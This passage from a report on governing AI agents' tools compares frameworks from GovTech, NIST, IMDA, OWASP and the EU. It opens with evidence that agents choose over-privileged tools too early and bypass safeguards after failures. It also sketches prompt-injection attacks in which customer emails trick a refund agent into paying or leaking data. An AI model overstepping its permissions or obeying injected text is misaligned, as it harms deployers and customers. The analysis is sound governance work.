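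Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after one failure and in 35 after two. Persistence after an error helped the agent with the full disk, but here it led agents to bypass safeguards when they only needed to wait a moment.

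Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a short note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Early use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 points, or half. Irrelevant notes in the same format had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the content. On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once.

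Labels worked better alongside an instruction to use the least powerful tool. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half of the scenarios still did not meet that standard, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an addition to enforced limits. If a task never needs the powerful tool, the simplest solution is not to connect it.

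### Writing code in place of tool calls

Developers increasingly let agents write programs that call tools. Varda and Pai suggest in *Code Mode* that this works well because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but few examples of tool calls, most of them artificial. Willison (2025) reports in *Code execution with MCP* that he stopped using MCP with coding agents and uses command-line programs instead.

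Anthropic illustrates the method with a manager who wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. If the model requests each person's expenses in a separate call, it receives more than 2,000 items and has to add them up itself. If it instead writes a short program that fetches the expenses, adds them and compares them with the budgets, it receives only the names and totals of the two or three people over budget.

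In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared code with separate tool calls on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Code reduced token use by 70% to 90% for three open models. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2%, and Nemotron 3 Nano's from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma 4 26B improved by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The advantage depended on good documentation, because a program has to handle a tool's result before the model has seen it. When Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with separate calls.

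Code also changes the risks. A program may take twenty actions before the model sees any result, so a mistaken assumption can affect all twenty. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* that code saved tokens and time but gave attackers many more ways to interfere, partly because tool results from outside now pass directly into a running program.

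Some designs keep much of the control that separate calls provide. In Anthropic's version, the program pauses at each tool call and the request still goes to the developer's application, which can check or refuse it. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post from the internet company Cloudflare with the same title as Varda and Pai's, describes a server with two tools, one to search for functions and one to run code that uses them. They cover more than 2,500 functions in about 1,000 tokens, whereas a separate tool for each function would take 1.17 million. The code runs in a sandbox that has no files or environment variables and by default can't contact other websites. The user chooses permissions when connecting the agent, and a program that tries to go beyond them fails.

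## Should rules attach to tools, capabilities or permissions?

Governments and researchers have built frameworks around tools, capabilities and permissions, and the choice affects which dangers an assessor finds. A regulator who counted tools would rate Cloudflare's two-tool server as simpler than a calendar server with four. Listing the capabilities that Cloudflare's server gives an agent would produce a long list, but a regulator who checked permissions might find that a particular agent can only look things up.

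To see the differences, suppose an online shop connects a language model to three tools, which read customers' emails, look up orders in its database and issue refunds. Refunds of up to $50 go through automatically, and an employee must approve anything larger. The agent can't reply to customers, so the shop's payment software sends them a standard notice.

### Starting from capabilities

Under GovTech's framework, a developer lists what the system can do, looks up the risks of each capability, adopts safeguards for the risks that matter and then judges what risk remains. Khoo and colleagues based the framework on capabilities because separate rules for every tool would be too detailed and would soon become obsolete or inconsistent. In Stein's census, the number of public MCP tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later, which supports their concern. Khoo and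 colleagues also argue that people without technical training find it easier to think about actions than tools. For example, a shop manager can discuss what might go wrong with refunds without knowing what MCP is.

The entries on GovTech's list for business transactions and for file and data management clearly fit the shop's agent. Those for planning, tool choice and language would also apply. Together, these entries add 15 risks from the draft risk register to the 18 that apply to every agent. The 15 include transactions beyond the agent's authority, leaked payment credentials, exposed customer data and malicious instructions hidden in files or data.

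The developer then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below a threshold the company chooses. For an imaginary research agent, Khoo and colleagues reduced 38 risks to 10, which needed 17 safeguards. (They seem to have counted from a longer draft of the register, because two of the ten have numbers beyond the end of the published list.) The research agent's owner ignored any risk with a likelihood below 4, while the owner of an app-building agent used a threshold of 3. This flexibility suits a company managing its own affairs, but under a public rule, careless companies could avoid work by setting high thresholds.

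The capability labels are also coarse. GovTech Singapore applies the framework to a fact-checking agent that can search an internal database but can't change it. The agent is still labeled as having file and data management, which includes the risk of deleting tables. GovTech scores that risk 1 for both impact and likelihood and drops it. For the app-building agent, which can change files and databases, Khoo and colleagues score the same risk 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Permissions therefore greatly affect the result, but they enter the assessment only through scores the developer picks. If the shop later let its agent edit orders as well as read them, the agent's list of capabilities would stay the same.

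A more likely problem for the shop is an email that persuades the agent to refund an order that arrived safely. This can happen only if the agent can both read a stranger's text and make payments, which the register lists separately. Khoo and colleagues leave risks that arise from combining capabilities to the final step, the review of remaining risk. They concede that such risks are intrinsically difficult to identify. GovTech offers developers some questions to consider but no standard template.

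### Access, reversibility and autonomy

NIST published two classifications of tools in August 2025, following its workshop that January. One sorts tools by function, which gives developers a common vocabulary for telling customers what an agent can do. In this classification, the inbox and database tools count as perception and the refund tool counts as action.

The other, which combines read or write access with trusted or untrusted surroundings, is more useful here. The refund tool belongs in its middle category, constrained writing, and the surroundings are untrusted because strangers write the emails. That puts the shop's agent in the same cell as an agent that operates a web browser. This is a good result for two quick questions, because it captures both the untrusted text and the power to act on it. But an agent that could refund $50,000 and one that could only add a note to a customer's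 file would also fall into that cell.

NIST acknowledges that a tool's risk classification would depend on how a company deploys it. Some workshop participants suggested combining several classifications. Other classifications they proposed included whether an action is reversible and how easily people can observe its effects.

Singapore's framework for agents combines more of these factors. IMDA tells organisations to consider the range of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible and how much autonomy the agent has. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who reviews every action to one who only observes. The shop's $50 limit puts its agent at the third level, where people approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. If the shop removed the limit, the agent's tools and its entries on GovTech's list would stay the same, but its autonomy would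 be higher by IMDA's measure.

The framework is also recent. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it that May after comments from more than 60 companies, adding system complexity and the use of third-party products to the factors organisations should weigh.

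### Trimming what the agent doesn't need

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research worry instead that people might lose control of a highly advanced AI system. They would ideally assess capabilities and propensities, but they found no agreement on which ones could lead to such a loss or how much of each would be too much. For example, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind set one at substantially accelerating AI progress. Stix and colleagues therefore propose examining a system's deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), affordances and permissions, all of which people can limit now.

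They illustrate this with an assistant that manages someone's email. It doesn't need internet access to answer messages, so they would remove that access. It doesn't need permission to delete messages either, since archiving tidies an inbox just as well and lets the owner get the messages back. They suggest letting it attach files only from one folder, and showing it when the owner is busy but not why.

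The same method works well on the refund agent. The shop is not a high-stakes context in their sense, which covers settings such as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. All three tools are necessary for the job. But the permissions could be narrower, because the agent needs access only to the orders of the customer who wrote, and refunds need to go only to the card used for the purchase. With that limit on refunds, a dishonest customer could still get an undeserved refund, but an injected instruction couldn't send the money to a stranger's account. GovTech's and NIST's categories alone would not lead a developer to such specific limits.

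However, Stix and colleagues explicitly leave prompt injection out of their example, even though an assistant that reads strangers' email is an obvious target. They also can't set capabilities aside completely, because two questions on their checklist require knowing what the model can do: whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more access, and what each new affordance would allow a system with its capabilities to do.

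OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, calls a related problem "excessive agency" and divides it into too much functionality, too much permission and too much autonomy. The distinction is helpful because each needs a different fix. The shop's agent would have too much functionality if its payment tool could charge cards as well as refund them, too much permission if its database account could read every customer's records, and too much autonomy if it could pay refunds of any size without approval.

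But an agent with nothing in excess can still do its job badly. If a trick for getting undeserved refunds spread among the shop's customers, 1,000 of them could take $50,000 without anyone exceeding the $50 limit. A developer who checks only for excess might approve this agent, because its job is to pay small refunds.

### What the model's developer and the regulator can see

The EU wrote its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for companies that develop the underlying models, not for businesses that use them. An appendix lists sources of systemic risk, including model capabilities such as offensive hacking, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The Code treats access to tools as a source of risk separate from a model's capabilities and tendencies.

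A systemic risk, as Stix and colleagues quote the Code, has a "significant impact on the Union market" and can spread at scale. Mistaken refunds at one shop don't come close to meeting that definition. But suppose ten thousand shops run agents on the same model, and the same wording can trick all of them into issuing refunds. Each shop would see only a few odd refunds, while the model's developer would have a much better chance of seeing the pattern and correcting the model. Even a careful assessment of one shop alone would miss this danger.

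Stein proposes that governments also monitor the tools themselves, and tried this on payment tools in a project with Britain's financial authorities. Stein's institute names the Bank of England as its partner. The main advantage is early warning. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made one and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator watching the public sites would have known that agents would soon manage people's calendars.

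But the regulator would learn very little about the refund agent. If its payment tool came from a public server, the regulator would see one more download, but not the $50 limit or the fact that the agent reads strangers' emails. If the shop had written the tool itself, the regulator would see nothing. Stein acknowledges both gaps and recommends the method mainly for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data.

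The method may also not stay useful for long. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62%. So far, AI has mostly added to the supply of public tools, but Stein expects the counts to become useless if agents start building private tools as needed. General-purpose tools are a more immediate problem, because a regulator who knows only that an agent has a browser can't infer much about what it does.

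### Which of them should carry the rule

A rule should be triggered whenever an agent becomes more dangerous, and only then. The table lists four changes the shop might make and shows which would alter a record of the agent's tools, of its capabilities under GovTech's categories, or of its permissions.

| Change to the refund agent | Tools | Capabilities | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another supplier's tool for looking up orders** | Yes | No | No |
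| **Automatic refunds of up to $5,000 instead of $50** | No | No | Yes |
| **Ability to reply to customers** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A more capable model** | No | No | No |

Permissions are the best of the three for setting limits on a particular agent. A rule based on tools would be triggered by the new supplier, which probably deserves a security check but leaves the agent doing the same work. Neither that rule nor one based on capabilities would be triggered by a hundredfold increase in the money at stake, because only the permissions change. Software can also enforce a permission whatever the model outputs, and an inspector can test it by trying to issue a refund of $51.

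That advantage disappears if a permission covers less than people think. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, describes folder rules that covered only one of the ways an agent could open files, and a demonstration mode that turned off automatic checks without notice. Users couldn't see where these limits stopped. The shop might make the same mistake if it builds the $50 limit into the refund tool. The limit wouldn't stop an agent that reached the payment service another way or split a $90 refund into two.

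The shop would do better to forbid its agent from refunding more than $50 on any order, by any means, without approval. This rule names an action, as GovTech's framework does, and sets a limit that software can enforce at the payment service. It also still applies if the agent's tools change. Stein similarly suggests that regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers or legal registrations. Such a rule would apply both to an agent with a payment tool and to one that clicks through a bank's website.

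Capability lists are better suited to deciding how much scrutiny an agent deserves. An agent that moves money should get more than one that searches the web, and a manager can sort agents on that basis without reading their permission settings. But capability labels are too broad to serve as limits, because "business transactions" covers both a $5 refund and a company takeover.

If the shop installs a more capable model, the danger may change even though the three records stay the same. Narrower permissions would limit what the new model could do with the database. But only testing the model with its actual tools and some dishonest emails would show the shop whether it is easier or harder to talk into a $40 refund.

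Tests of the model can't replace limits on its permissions either. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that careful training may not make an agent safe if its deployers have given it broad permissions. The developer who trains the model and the deployer who connects it to tools and accounts are usually different companies. Rules therefore need to bind both if they are to improve the model and control permissions such as the shop's refund limit.

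### When an approved agent gets a new tool

Suppose the shop has assessed and approved its agent, then decides to let it reply to customers. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit for such changes, even for a new plugin, that includes a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. They were concerned with catastrophic risks and deliberately gave little weight to cost. Taken literally, their proposal would be unworkable for ordinary agents, because a company can connect a new tool in an afternoon and an agent with a terminal can write one during a task.

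The reply tool still supports their argument. On GovTech's list, it adds the capability of official communication, which brings two new risks. Customers may not realise that a machine wrote the message, and the agent may make promises that the shop can't keep. The greater danger comes from combining the tool with what the agent could already do. It could already read strangers' text and look up private data, and now it can also send information out, which completes the combination that Willison warns about. A customer could send an email instructing the agent to reply with someone else's address.

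Exposure of sensitive data was already on the register, but the shop scored it when the agent had no way to write to anyone. A developer who assessed only the new tool, or only the two new risks, would miss the change. If *F* is the set of affordances the agent had before, *t* is the new tool and *B* again gives the set of things the system can do, the assessment needs to cover

*B*(*F* ∪ {*t*}) \ *B*(*F*),

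which is everything the agent can do with the new tool that it couldn't do without it.

The same formula shows whether a change calls for a full reassessment. Another supplier's lookup tool adds nothing to the set, so a check on the supplier is enough. A higher refund limit does add to it, even though no tool has changed. A more capable model changes *B* itself, so the whole assessment is out of date. Nobody can list these sets completely, but a company can look for warning signs, such as an agent's first access to strangers' text, private data, money, code execution or a channel to the outside. Sharkey and colleagues' principle that auditing should increase with both a system's capabilities and its affordances also supports a light check for small changes and a thorough one for large ones.

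Some changes happen without any decision by the shop. A supplier may add functions to a tool the shop connected months ago, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* notes that extensions and registries can reopen a system its owners had closed off. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment both at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one or the inbox comes to hold more confidential material. Regular reviews would catch at least some unannounced changes.

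Current rules aimed at AI require much less of the shop. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by demanding information, gaining access to a model or recalling it. Developers must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, they have two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, including loss of control.

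These duties fall on the model's developer, and the reporting duties begin only after something has gone wrong. They don't require the shop to reassess its agent before the agent sends its first reply, although data protection law still covers what the shop does with its customers' details. IMDA's framework comes closest to Sharkey and colleagues' proposal. Its May 2026 revision added recommendations for managing changes so that small ones don't have outsized effects as systems become more complex. But IMDA's framework and NIST's classifications are guidance, so the shop doesn't have to adopt either.
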